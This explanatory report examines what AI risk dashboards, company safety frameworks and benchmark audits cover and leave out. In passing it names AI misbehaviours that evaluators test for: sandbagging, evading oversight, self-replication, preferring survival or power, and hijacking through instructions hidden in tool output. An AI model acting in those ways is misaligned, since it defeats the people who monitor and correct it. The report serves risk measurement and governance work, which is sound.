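# What AI risk dashboards leave out: omitted capabilities, excluded harms and their effect on the signal

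## What AI risk dashboards measure, and what coverage means

An AI risk dashboard is a regularly updated display of measurements related to the dangers of artificial intelligence. Research groups, charities, governments and AI companies run them, some publicly and some for internal use. Officials, journalists and others who do not test AI models themselves read the public ones to learn whether the danger is rising or falling, and whether one company's models are more worrying than another's. A general-purpose technology can go wrong in far more ways than anyone can test, so the operator of a dashboard has to choose which tests, incident counts or expert grades to include. A different selection can change the answer to either question.

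This report uses "monitor" to mean any dashboard, index or tracker. An *indicator* is a single measurement used as evidence about a risk, such as a model's score on a test, the number of incidents in a month, or a reviewer's grade. An *index* is one number or grade that the operator computes from several indicators. Operators usually group their indicators into broad *risk domains*, such as cyber offence. Many indicators are *proxies*, which stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it would succeed, so they give it puzzles in a simulated network, or ask it for attack code and note whether it refuses.

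Those two tests measure different things, since a model's *capability* is what it can do and its *propensity* is what it tends to do. One model may be able to write working malware but refuse almost every request for it, while another agrees readily but produces code that does not run. A test of skill would rank the first model as more dangerous, and a test of refusal would rank the second. Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the EU AI Act. The Code has them consider both capabilities and propensities, along with a model's affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has in use), according to *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the Code with company safety policies. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks,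 arguing that an assessment of systemic risk has to go beyond capability.

A *harm* is damage to people, institutions or the environment, whether or not a dangerous capability caused it. A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose causes harm through incompetence, which tests for dangerous capabilities would not detect. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that risk analysts need to move from isolated measures of capability to explaining how harm arises among the people and institutions around a system, a shift that most dashboards have made only in part.

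### From a broad risk to a displayed grade

It is easiest to see how a dashboard turns a risk into a grade when its makers have published every step. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dashboard, the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index. It grades 18 models in four risk domains, using 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One domain is cyber offence, which the team defines as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical systems.

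Nobody can test a heading that broad, so the team matched benchmarks to specific harms, and harms to domains, using the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. The mapping includes fraud and other cybercrime, for example, because a benchmark for that harm exists. The dashboard leaves out any harm that has no benchmark, however serious. It also leaves out harms whose benchmarks the team judged to be weak evidence, since it uses only a selection from the full mapping.

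AgentHarm is a benchmark designed to measure how harmful AI agents are (agents being models that carry out tasks in several steps, usually with software tools). EuroSafeAI gives models AgentHarm's cybercrime and fraud tasks without any tools, so the test measures whether a model agrees to help, not whether it could complete the tasks, as the dashboard's own description makes clear. Two other benchmarks also count towards the cyber grade, one made up of requests for offensive code and the other of prompts based on a catalogue of real attackers' techniques. The dashboard labels another two "diagnostic" and does not count them. One of these measures whether an attacker can hijack a model by hiding an instruction in a tool's output, so a model's resistance to hijacking does not affect its cyber grade.

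Next the team limits how many items each benchmark can contribute, screens for items that closely resemble one another and removes the surplus evenly. This keeps one large benchmark from outweighing the others, but it can also remove the only item about an unusual kind of attack.

For each remaining item, the pipeline ignores the model's answer to the original wording, because the model may have seen a public benchmark in training. It scores the answers to several reworded versions and to a version set in a simulated workplace. Where the benchmark has no fixed answer key, two language models grade the responses against a rubric. Rewording can change the harm an item tests. A human rater compared 24 altered cyber items with their originals and judged that 22 still tested the same harm. The average does not weight requests by how much damage they would do, so agreeing to a petty fraud counts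 against a model as much as agreeing to a ruinous one.

Finally, the dashboard averages the scores and converts the mean to a grade. In the published snapshot, Anthropic's models score 93.8 on AgentHarm, 73.4 on the attackers' techniques and 52.6 on the requests for offensive code. The mean is 73.3, a B. Visitors can expand the row to see the three scores, but those who read only the grade can't tell that the models turned down nearly all of one kind of request and did far worse on another.

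### Four kinds of monitor

The Systemic Risk Index relies on model tests, as does Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows models from 15 developers worldwide and whose first report covers the third quarter of 2025. AI companies run similar tests internally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members typically test for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automation of sophisticated cyber-attacks, and autonomous AI research. Model tests can give warning of a danger before anyone is harmed, but only if somebody foresaw the danger well enough to write a test for it. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page carries another version of the index, an "Alignment Index" with four different dimensions derived partly from the requirements of the EU AI Act. Its grades are not comparable with those on the Systemic Risk Index.

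Incident records start from events that have already happened. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor is updated daily by software that retrieves AI-related events from a service processing more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups reports from the same data into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and synthetic media. The Responsible AI Collaborative has a separate collection, the AI Incident Database. Incident records can include harms that no tester thought of, but only if someone noticed the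 harm, connected it with AI and reported it. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards.

A third body of evidence concerns what companies do. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute organised that evidence under 37 indicators, including two new ones on how companies respond to major safety incidents and how they govern military use of their models. A company with a dangerous model can still get a good mark. The indicator for dangerous capability evaluations, for instance, tracks whether a company tests its models for harmful capabilities, so thorough testing can earn credit even when the results are alarming. Four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results, so the index also partly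 measures the models themselves.

Monitors of capability trends track what the best models can do over time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is probably the best known. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, then estimates how long a task can take a person before an AI agent's chance of completing it falls to 50%. The latest listed addition, on 8 May 2026, is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI also displays time horizons, but its *METR Time Horizons* page takes them directly from METR's analysis, so agreement between the two curves is not independent evidence.

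The British government's AI Security Institute has broader coverage. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The first edition appeared on 18 December 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), and covers only models released by October of that year. In 2026 the institute reported that, on a set of tests it calls "narrow", the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone was growing faster than its earlier trends had implied.

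| Monitor | Run by | Unit of measurement | Risk domains or subject areas | One thing it does not attempt to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Risk Index | EuroSafeAI | Score out of 100 and letter grade, per model or provider | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Compliance with the law |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI | Risk index per model in each domain, beside capability and safety scores | Cyber offence; biological risks; chemical risks; loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
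| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | One incident or hazard, assembled from news articles | Health; critical infrastructure; rights; property, communities and environment | Events that the news does not report |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | One incident | Harms that people attribute to AI systems | What models are capable of |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Letter grade and grade-point score, per company | Risk assessment; current harms; safety frameworks; existential safety; governance; information sharing | The level of dangerous capability in each model |
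| Time horizons | METR | Human working time of the tasks an agent completes at 50% or 80% reliability | Software engineering; machine learning; cybersecurity | Work that depends on prior context or on other people |
| Time horizons, republished | Epoch AI | As for METR | As for METR | Anything beyond METR's results |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | UK AI Security Institute | Success rates, scores relative to human experts, task length | Cyber; chemistry and biology; autonomy; loss of control; safeguards; societal impacts | Differences between named models or developers |

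Entries that share a heading in the fourth column are not always comparable. "Loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, appears in three rows. EuroSafeAI uses forced-choice questions to test a model's preference for power, resources or survival. Concordia AI uses an honesty benchmark as a proxy, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can carry out simplified steps towards copying itself onto other computers. A model could plausibly do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

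### Coverage, and what it leaves aside

A monitor's coverage is *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of risks on a stated list and *k* is the number of those risks for which the monitor has at least one valid indicator. This figure depends heavily on which risks the list includes.

A coverage figure is almost meaningless without the list of risks it is based on. The EU Code names four risks that signatories must always consider: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Concordia AI's platform has indicators for loss of control, cyber offence, chemical risks and biological risks. If the chemical and biological indicators together are enough to count CBRN as covered, the platform covers three of the four risks, or 75%. If CBRN is split into its four parts, the same indicators cover four of seven risks, or 57%. Both figures assume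 that the indicators are valid.

Because a risk counts as covered if it has at least one indicator, a single limited indicator counts as much as a dozen thorough ones. EuroSafeAI's dashboard reaches 100% coverage on the Code's list of four risks, although it relies on its one set of forced-choice questions for loss of control. A finer list would reveal how little the dashboard measures there, because each aspect of loss of control would be a separate entry.

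Three other properties of a measurement are easily confused with coverage. *Accuracy* is how close a figure comes to the true value of the thing measured. METR (2026) puts the historical error on its time horizons at a factor of about two in each direction, with larger errors for recent models. Halving that error would make the figures more accurate but would not add any new kinds of task. *Validity* is whether the quantity measured bears on the risk it is listed under. Under harmful manipulation, EuroSafeAI includes a test that asks a model to name role models of a given nationality and marks it down for lists that lean towards figures from autocratic regimes. Even if those lists are scored very accurately, they may reveal little about a model's readiness to manipulate whole populations. The definition of coverage includes validity because an indicator that measures the wrong thing does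 not cover the risk.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts an international safety standard's definition of risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. Coverage accounts for neither. A monitor with indicators for nine minor risks and none for a catastrophic one would score 90% on a list of those ten risks, even though the risk it omits could outweigh the nine it includes.

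### Exclusions, blind spots and low readings

An omission from a monitor is an *exclusion* if the operator chose it and said so, and a *blind spot* if the operator has not recognised it or has not disclosed it.

Jackson and colleagues give a clear example of an exclusion in neighbouring work on modelling AI risk. They cover catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and state that questions specific to labour displacement or algorithmic bias are out of scope. Readers may disagree with that choice, but they know to look elsewhere for those subjects. Self-replication is a blind spot in EuroSafeAI's dashboard, which displays a grade for loss of control but has no indicator of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The accompanying paper does not list this among its omissions.

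Emmerson and colleagues candidly acknowledge that their coverage is uneven and that some harms may be weakly represented or absent, which is more than many operators do. But this general warning does not tell readers which harms are missing. Until the operator names those harms, they remain blind spots rather than exclusions.

The distinction matters most when a dashboard's readings are low. A low reading is evidence of low risk only for what the dashboard measured. One valid indicator is enough to show that a serious danger exists, whatever else went unmeasured, but ruling out serious danger would require low readings across everything that could be dangerous.

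For example, suppose a list contains ten risks and a monitor covers seven of them, with readings that are all low and correct. Suppose also that each of the other three has a one-in-ten chance of being high, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of these three is high is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Fifty more tests of the seven covered risks would not change that figure. One valid test of an eighth risk, if it came out low, would reduce it to 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

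This calculation's weak point is that it assumes the risks are independent. AI risks share causes, above all general improvement in the models, so a low reading in one area should lower one's estimate for neighbouring areas at least somewhat. METR's results support this, since it found similar exponential growth in time horizons across several kinds of work besides software, but the levels were far apart. Using the same method, METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for its mostly software and research tasks, and it puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Anyone who had measured only coffee-making would have badly underestimated the model's coding ability. Shared trends make it reasonable to expect that an unmeasured capability is growing too, but they are a poor guide to its current level.

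Readers of dashboards do not reliably allow for what a score leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the Systemic Risk Index and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty reported understanding what the displayed score represents, but only ten reported understanding what it does not represent, even though the dashboard was designed to expose its assumptions. This was a small convenience sample and the answers were self-reported, so the true proportions could well be lower.

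## How risk domains are chosen or left out

Dashboard operators have to settle on risk domains before they select tests, but they can take the domains from an existing list. EuroSafeAI uses the four risks named in the EU Code of Practice, and Concordia AI's domains overlap heavily with the risks that AI companies watch for in their own models. Of the two, only EuroSafeAI's dashboard covers persuasion, and neither covers job losses. These differences come mostly from the source lists, which companies and governments wrote for their own purposes.

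The companies' lists appear in documents called frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its most advanced models for, how much capability would call for extra precautions, and what those precautions are. The precautions can include holding a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had followed by mid-2025.

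### Four criteria and three test cases

The industry's reasoning is easiest to follow in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of how the Forum's six member companies at the time chose their domains. It describes four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

- *Heightened marginal risk.* AI adds to the danger, compared with existing tools such as search engines.
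- *Severity and scale.* Many people could suffer severe harm, or economic damage could run to tens of billions of dollars.
- *Credibility.* There is a believable path from the model to the extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- *Velocity and irreversibility.* The harm could be instantaneous or impossible to undo, so developers might have no time to react.

The Forum gives no rule for a risk that meets only three of its four criteria. This matters little for biological weapons, which meet all four, but a good deal for mass persuasion and labour displacement (people losing their jobs to AI). Neither is among the domains where the Forum sees a consensus, and the entries for them below are inferences from its criteria.

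| Criterion | Biological weapons | Mass persuasion | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Yes, if a model lets novices do what only experts could do before | Disputed: propaganda is old, but one model can hold millions of tailored conversations | Yes, by definition |
| Severity and scale | Yes: a pandemic could kill millions | Possible, but hard to express in deaths or dollars | Yes, in dollars |
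| Credibility | Yes | Yes for changing opinions, less clear for extreme harm | Yes |
| Velocity or irreversibility | Yes | Usually slow, though a stolen election is hard to undo | Slow, and partly reversible |

Labour displacement happens too slowly to qualify. Jobs disappear over months and years, and a government can respond in the meantime. The losses could still be severe enough. If 500,000 people lost jobs paying $50,000 a year and stayed out of work for a year, they would lose $25 billion in wages, which is within the Forum's range. Employers and customers would gain some of that money, so the loss to the economy would be smaller. The Forum also writes of severe impacts on "public safety and national security", and unemployment is not usually counted under either.

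Persuasion is the borderline case, because whether it meets the criteria depends on which scenario one has in mind. Someone who thinks of a slow drift in public opinion will leave it out, while someone who thinks of a false report spreading just before an election may well include it.

The Frontier Model Forum reports a consensus covering CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior", meaning models that pursue aims in conflict with human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. The consensus is loose, since the Forum claims only that every member's framework includes risks from at least two of these three domains.

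### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI's changes to its list of risk categories are the most fully documented. Under its first framework, a beta version, OpenAI scored models in each tracked category and committed to deploying only those that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Persuasion was one of the categories, so in principle OpenAI could not have deployed a model that was too persuasive.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these for every deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. A lower tier of research categories includes nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous replication, and sandbagging (a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in tests than in real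 use). For these, OpenAI develops threat models (accounts of who might cause what harm, and how) and tries to devise better measurements.

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria. Four are close to the Forum's: the risk must be plausible, severe, "net new" (not achievable with the tools of about 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's threshold for severity is higher than the Forum's, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Labour displacement would have to eliminate around four million jobs paying $50,000 a year to cause annual losses of even $200 billion.

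The fifth criterion is that the risk must be measurable, meaning that someone can build a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. This requirement can keep a risk off the main list for reasons unrelated to how much harm it could do, as seems to have happened in part with nuclear weapons. The company says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it also points to physical barriers such as access to fissile material. The three tracked categories are therefore not a ranking of the worst dangers.

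OpenAI's framework no longer includes persuasion in either tier, and the company gives two reasons. First, it says many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it points to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations and its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. Second, it says persuasion does not meet the criteria for inclusion, since the framework covers only severe harms as OpenAI defines them. OpenAI does not estimate in its explanation how much harm persuasion could do, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the company thinks it falls.

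Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, as saying that OpenAI seemed to be shifting its approach and no longer treating persuasion as a core risk category. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was more critical. It said persuasion had been one of the best things in the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and expressed dismay that it had not even become a research category.

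Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still in force. OpenAI applied it on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra*, designating Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2 may soon be replaced, because the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

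On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Persuasion, which OpenAI removed thirteen months earlier, has therefore returned as harmful manipulation. The threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. That is much lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and the dollar figure is less than a hundredth as large. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

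OpenAI has only partly restored manipulation to its list. It defines capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. Nuclear weapons are also back on the list, under the CBRN heading, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. A dashboard that counted headings would show OpenAI as covering both risks, even though the document sets no threshold for either.

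### Google's addition of manipulation

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The first two versions appeared in May 2024 and February 2025, according to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

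The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, dated 17 April 2026) sets "critical capability levels" for CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. At these levels, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier of tracked levels for significant harm that falls short of severe. Google has set these for CBRN and for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to evade oversight and to work out the setting it is operating in), but not yet for cyber or manipulation.

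Under the Forum's criteria, slow harm counts against including a risk. Google agrees that harm from manipulation would come slowly but includes the risk anyway, with a threshold it marks as exploratory. It treats the slowness, together with society's ability to defend itself, as a reason not to demand security measures that would hold back innovation. It still recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for CBRN and cyber.

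| Document | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control and self-improvement | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; replication and long-range autonomy under research | Absent |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers, the upper ones for biological and chemical threats only | Tiers | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Listed, without tiers |
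| Google, version 3.1 | Critical and tracked levels | Critical level | Critical levels for automated research; tracked level for stealth | Critical level, exploratory |
| EU Code of Practice | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory (loss of control) | Mandatory |

The heading "manipulation" also means different things at different companies. Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a model to influence others. OpenAI defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. A chatbot that fosters emotional dependence in its users, without anyone using it to manipulate them, does not fit well under either.

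### Two public lists

The EU deliberately kept its list short but based it on a broad definition. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. Unlike OpenAI's criteria, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to be sudden.

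The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four specified risks and to decide which other risks are systemic for their own model. Its examples of other risks to consider include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Labour displacement could plausibly come under economic security.

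This second duty has added little so far, at least at the two companies discussed here. OpenAI describes a "holistic" process for identifying systemic risks and arrives at the four mandatory ones. Google says it considers a wide range of risks and continues to look for new domains. It also arrives at four, with automated research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in place of loss of control. The companies may have been right to exclude other risks, but outsiders cannot check, because neither company names the risks it considered and rejected when it explains its choice.

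On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The exclusion was deliberate, but it is narrower than the new name might suggest. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months later, still covers societal impacts and loss of control.

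### The argument for a short list

The case for keeping such lists short has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

One argument for limiting the number of risk domains is that attention is scarce. Checking a domain properly can require outside experts, laboratory studies and weeks of attempts to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for including a domain so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Many tests take little work, and OpenAI already runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, so adding a few more would take relatively little effort. But when a company adds a domain to its framework, it also has to write a threat model, set thresholds, build safeguards and be prepared to delay a product. That is a good reason for a company to limit its list, but a dashboard has to do hardly any of this when it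 adds a domain.

The next premise, that some harms are vastly worse than others, is hard to deny, but much depends on how one measures severity. A threshold that counts the damage from a single incident will miss harm spread thinly over many people. Suppose a fault in a popular assistant cost each of 500 million users $20 a year. The total would be $10 billion, ten times the figure in OpenAI's newer framework, but no single incident would come near that figure. Probability also matters, because a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths a year, so severity alone does not justify giving the rarer event priority.

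Defenders of the short list can answer that thinly spread harm is correctable, because people will notice it and the company can fix the fault, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. I find no flaw in that as a reason to treat catastrophes differently before release, but it assumes that somebody is counting the smaller losses.

The third premise is that a short list includes only harms attributable to a model. If people could do the same damage with a search engine, withholding the model would achieve nothing. But difficulty of attribution is weak evidence of safety. When a false story spreads, the model that wrote it, the platform that carried it and the people who shared it all contribute, and having several causes doesn't make the harm smaller.

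Developers can also miss a gradual rise in risk if they judge each model only by what it adds to those already available, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If five successive models each raised a risk by 10%, the total increase would be 1.1⁵ − 1, or about 61%, even though no single release looked alarming. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI uses one when it asks whether a harm was possible with the tools of 2021. However, it reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided it says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

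Measurement before release is the last of the four. A company can't act on a threshold if it can't tell whether a model has crossed it, so it makes sense to restrict release decisions to what it can test. But what it can test depends partly on what people have chosen to work on. OpenAI prefers to deal with manipulation after release, while Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method for measuring it in experiments. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign the participants to a model or to a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. If companies drop a domain because its tests are poor, they weaken the incentive to improve those tests. OpenAI's research categories are a sensible answer to this problem, which makes it odder that they omit persuasion.

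*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* takes the objection further, arguing that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is a doomed approach. Advanced models may cause harm by routes that no one has described, and a list restricted to well-understood routes would miss them. But a company can't write a threshold for a danger it can't describe. Broad monitoring for surprises seems more practical, and the Frontier Model Forum says that some developers do this by studying how people use their models after release.

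Supporters of short lists usually add that other rules and bodies cover whatever is left out. The Frontier Model Forum says that many developers have comprehensive policies for a broad range of risks, and that the framework is an extra layer for the most extreme ones. OpenAI and Google make similar statements about their own practices. This is often a fair description of who is responsible. Laws covered discrimination and privacy, for instance, long before chatbots existed.

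The claim that somebody else covers an omitted risk is much less convincing when it is about measurement. A law against a harm does not measure how often the harm occurs, and a company's ban on political manipulation does not measure how persuasive its next model will be. Anyone making the claim would have to name the organisation, what it measures and where it publishes the results. OpenAI does part of this for persuasion by naming its policies and investigating misuse, but those investigations cover only the campaigns its staff detect and can't measure a model's persuasiveness before release.

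### How a rule for halting releases becomes a picture of risk

Most of the argument for a short list of risk domains holds up well when the list is used as companies first used it, in a framework of "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a given level of capability, the developer adds safeguards or pauses. A false alarm under such a rule may delay a product and take up the time of scarce experts, so it is reasonable to include only dangers that are severe, sudden and testable in advance.

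Dashboard operators can then use the list for a very different purpose. Once companies and regulators need tests for certain domains, researchers have good reason to write them. A dashboard operator therefore finds many benchmarks for those domains and few for others. The domains also have the authority of a law or an industry consensus, so the operator adopts them as headings and gives the result a title such as "systemic risk" or "frontier AI risk". This can happen without anyone claiming that the list is complete. The EU Code explicitly treats its four mandatory risks as a minimum, but a dashboard that displays only those four presents them as the full set.

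Some of the criteria make little sense once the list is used for a dashboard. A dashboard can't halt anything, so a false alarm wastes some of readers' time and perhaps hurts the operator's credibility. It can therefore show weaker evidence, as long as it labels that evidence as weak. It can also report what happens after release, so it needn't cover only what developers can test beforehand.

The two purposes differ most on speed. A regularly updated display is of limited use against a sudden catastrophe, which may be over before the next update. It is well suited to harms that build up gradually, because readers can see a trend while there is still time to respond. Labour displacement fails the Forum's criteria mainly because it is slow, but its slowness would make it a natural subject for a dashboard.

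## Audits that compare benchmarks with a list of risks

A dashboard can take its headings from a respected list of risks and still measure little of what the list contains. Outsiders can check this with a coverage audit, which compares a set of tests or documents with a reference list of risks. Audits that examine different tests can seem to contradict each other. For example, in August 2025, researchers who had categorized almost 200,000 test questions reported that none tested whether a model can copy itself to other computers. In 2026, another team listed an entire benchmark for that ability.

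### From a list to a count

An auditor first chooses a reference list of risks, such as the EU Code's four mandatory risks or a catalogue of several dozen. Next, the auditor chooses the material to check, which could be a set of benchmarks, the individual questions inside them, or a collection of laws or company reports. A person or a language model then reads each item and attaches labels from the list. One item can receive several labels or none.

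Coding takes judgement, so a careful auditor has a second coder label some of the same items independently. The simple rate of agreement flatters the coders, since two people who labelled almost nothing would agree on nearly every item. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

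If two coders agree on 90% of items and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Finally, the auditor counts the labels and decides how many items a risk needs to be considered covered. Requiring more than one item can change the result a great deal, as it does in the August 2025 audit.

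### Bench-2-CoP

That audit, Bench-2-CoP ("benchmark to Code of Practice"), compares 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the Code's list of 13 model capabilities and nine propensities, which is much more detailed than the four risks. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, supplies 115,700 of the questions, and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, supplies 58,492. The other four benchmarks are CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA (790 questions built around common misconceptions), BIG-Bench Hard (23 kinds of task that powerful models have struggled with) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts).

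The corpus was too large to read by hand, so a language model labelled it. Specialists in AI safety, ethics and regulation first labelled a sample of 597 questions, checked their agreement on a fifth of it that more than one of them had labelled, and settled their differences by discussion. The team then tested three language models on the sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels agreed best with the specialists' (kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). Gemini then labelled the whole corpus. Its instructions were to attach a label if a question tested the attribute directly, if a correct answer required the attribute, or if the attribute was the question's main concern.

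| Label | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Capability | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | Capability | 31 |
| CBRN | Capability | 17 |
| Pursuit of goals or power | Propensity | 15 |
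| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research | Capability | 0 |
| Collusion with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |

Seventeen of the 22 labels have at least one question, so coverage is 77% if one question is enough for a label to count. In the same data, coverage falls to 55% (12 labels) if a label needs at least 100 questions, and to 27% (six labels) if it needs at least 1,000.

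The team's main percentages also depend on how they are calculated. Hallucination accounts for 53.7% of the questions in the corpus and bias for 28.9%. But the team prefers to calculate each label's share within each benchmark and then average the six shares, so that MMLU's size does not dominate the result. Hallucination then rises to 61.6%, reliability comes second at 31.2% and bias drops to third at 17.2%. This average is odd in its own way, because it gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700.

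The published figures also contain small inconsistencies. The overall table lists 104,640 questions on hallucination, but the breakdown by benchmark adds up to 106,680, and several other propensities differ by smaller amounts. These discrepancies do not affect the main finding, because the capability counts and the zeros match in both tables.

### What the zeros describe

The validation exercise supports the zeros less than the kappas suggest. If the corpus really contains only 31 questions on offensive cyber, a sample drawn the way the team drew it would include about 0.1 such questions on average, and about 0.05 on CBRN. The specialists therefore probably saw no examples of either, and the high kappas mostly reflect agreement on common labels such as hallucination and bias. They can't show how well Gemini recognises questions about evading oversight, because the sample may have contained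 none.

The zeros are still believable, because nobody would expect exam questions or a test for stereotypes to show whether a model can copy itself to another machine. But the finding is also less surprising, since the team chose six mostly general benchmarks and left out the tests that other researchers had built for dangerous capabilities.

Such tests are not hard to find. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that test how safely AI agents behave, and codes them against ten categories of risk. It classes six as primarily about autonomy and control, and another nine as primarily about risks from several agents interacting, including collusion. One of the six, RepliBench (2025), has 86 tasks on the steps of self-replication, including copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained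 model) and obtaining computing power. EuroSafeAI's index also has benchmarks for all four of the Code's risks.

The two audits have no benchmarks in common, mostly because of which kinds of tests they chose to include. Li and colleagues excluded general tests of model output, such as BBQ, and tests of pure capability. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues searched later, between January and March 2026, when the field had grown, and all six of their autonomy benchmarks date from 2025 or 2026.

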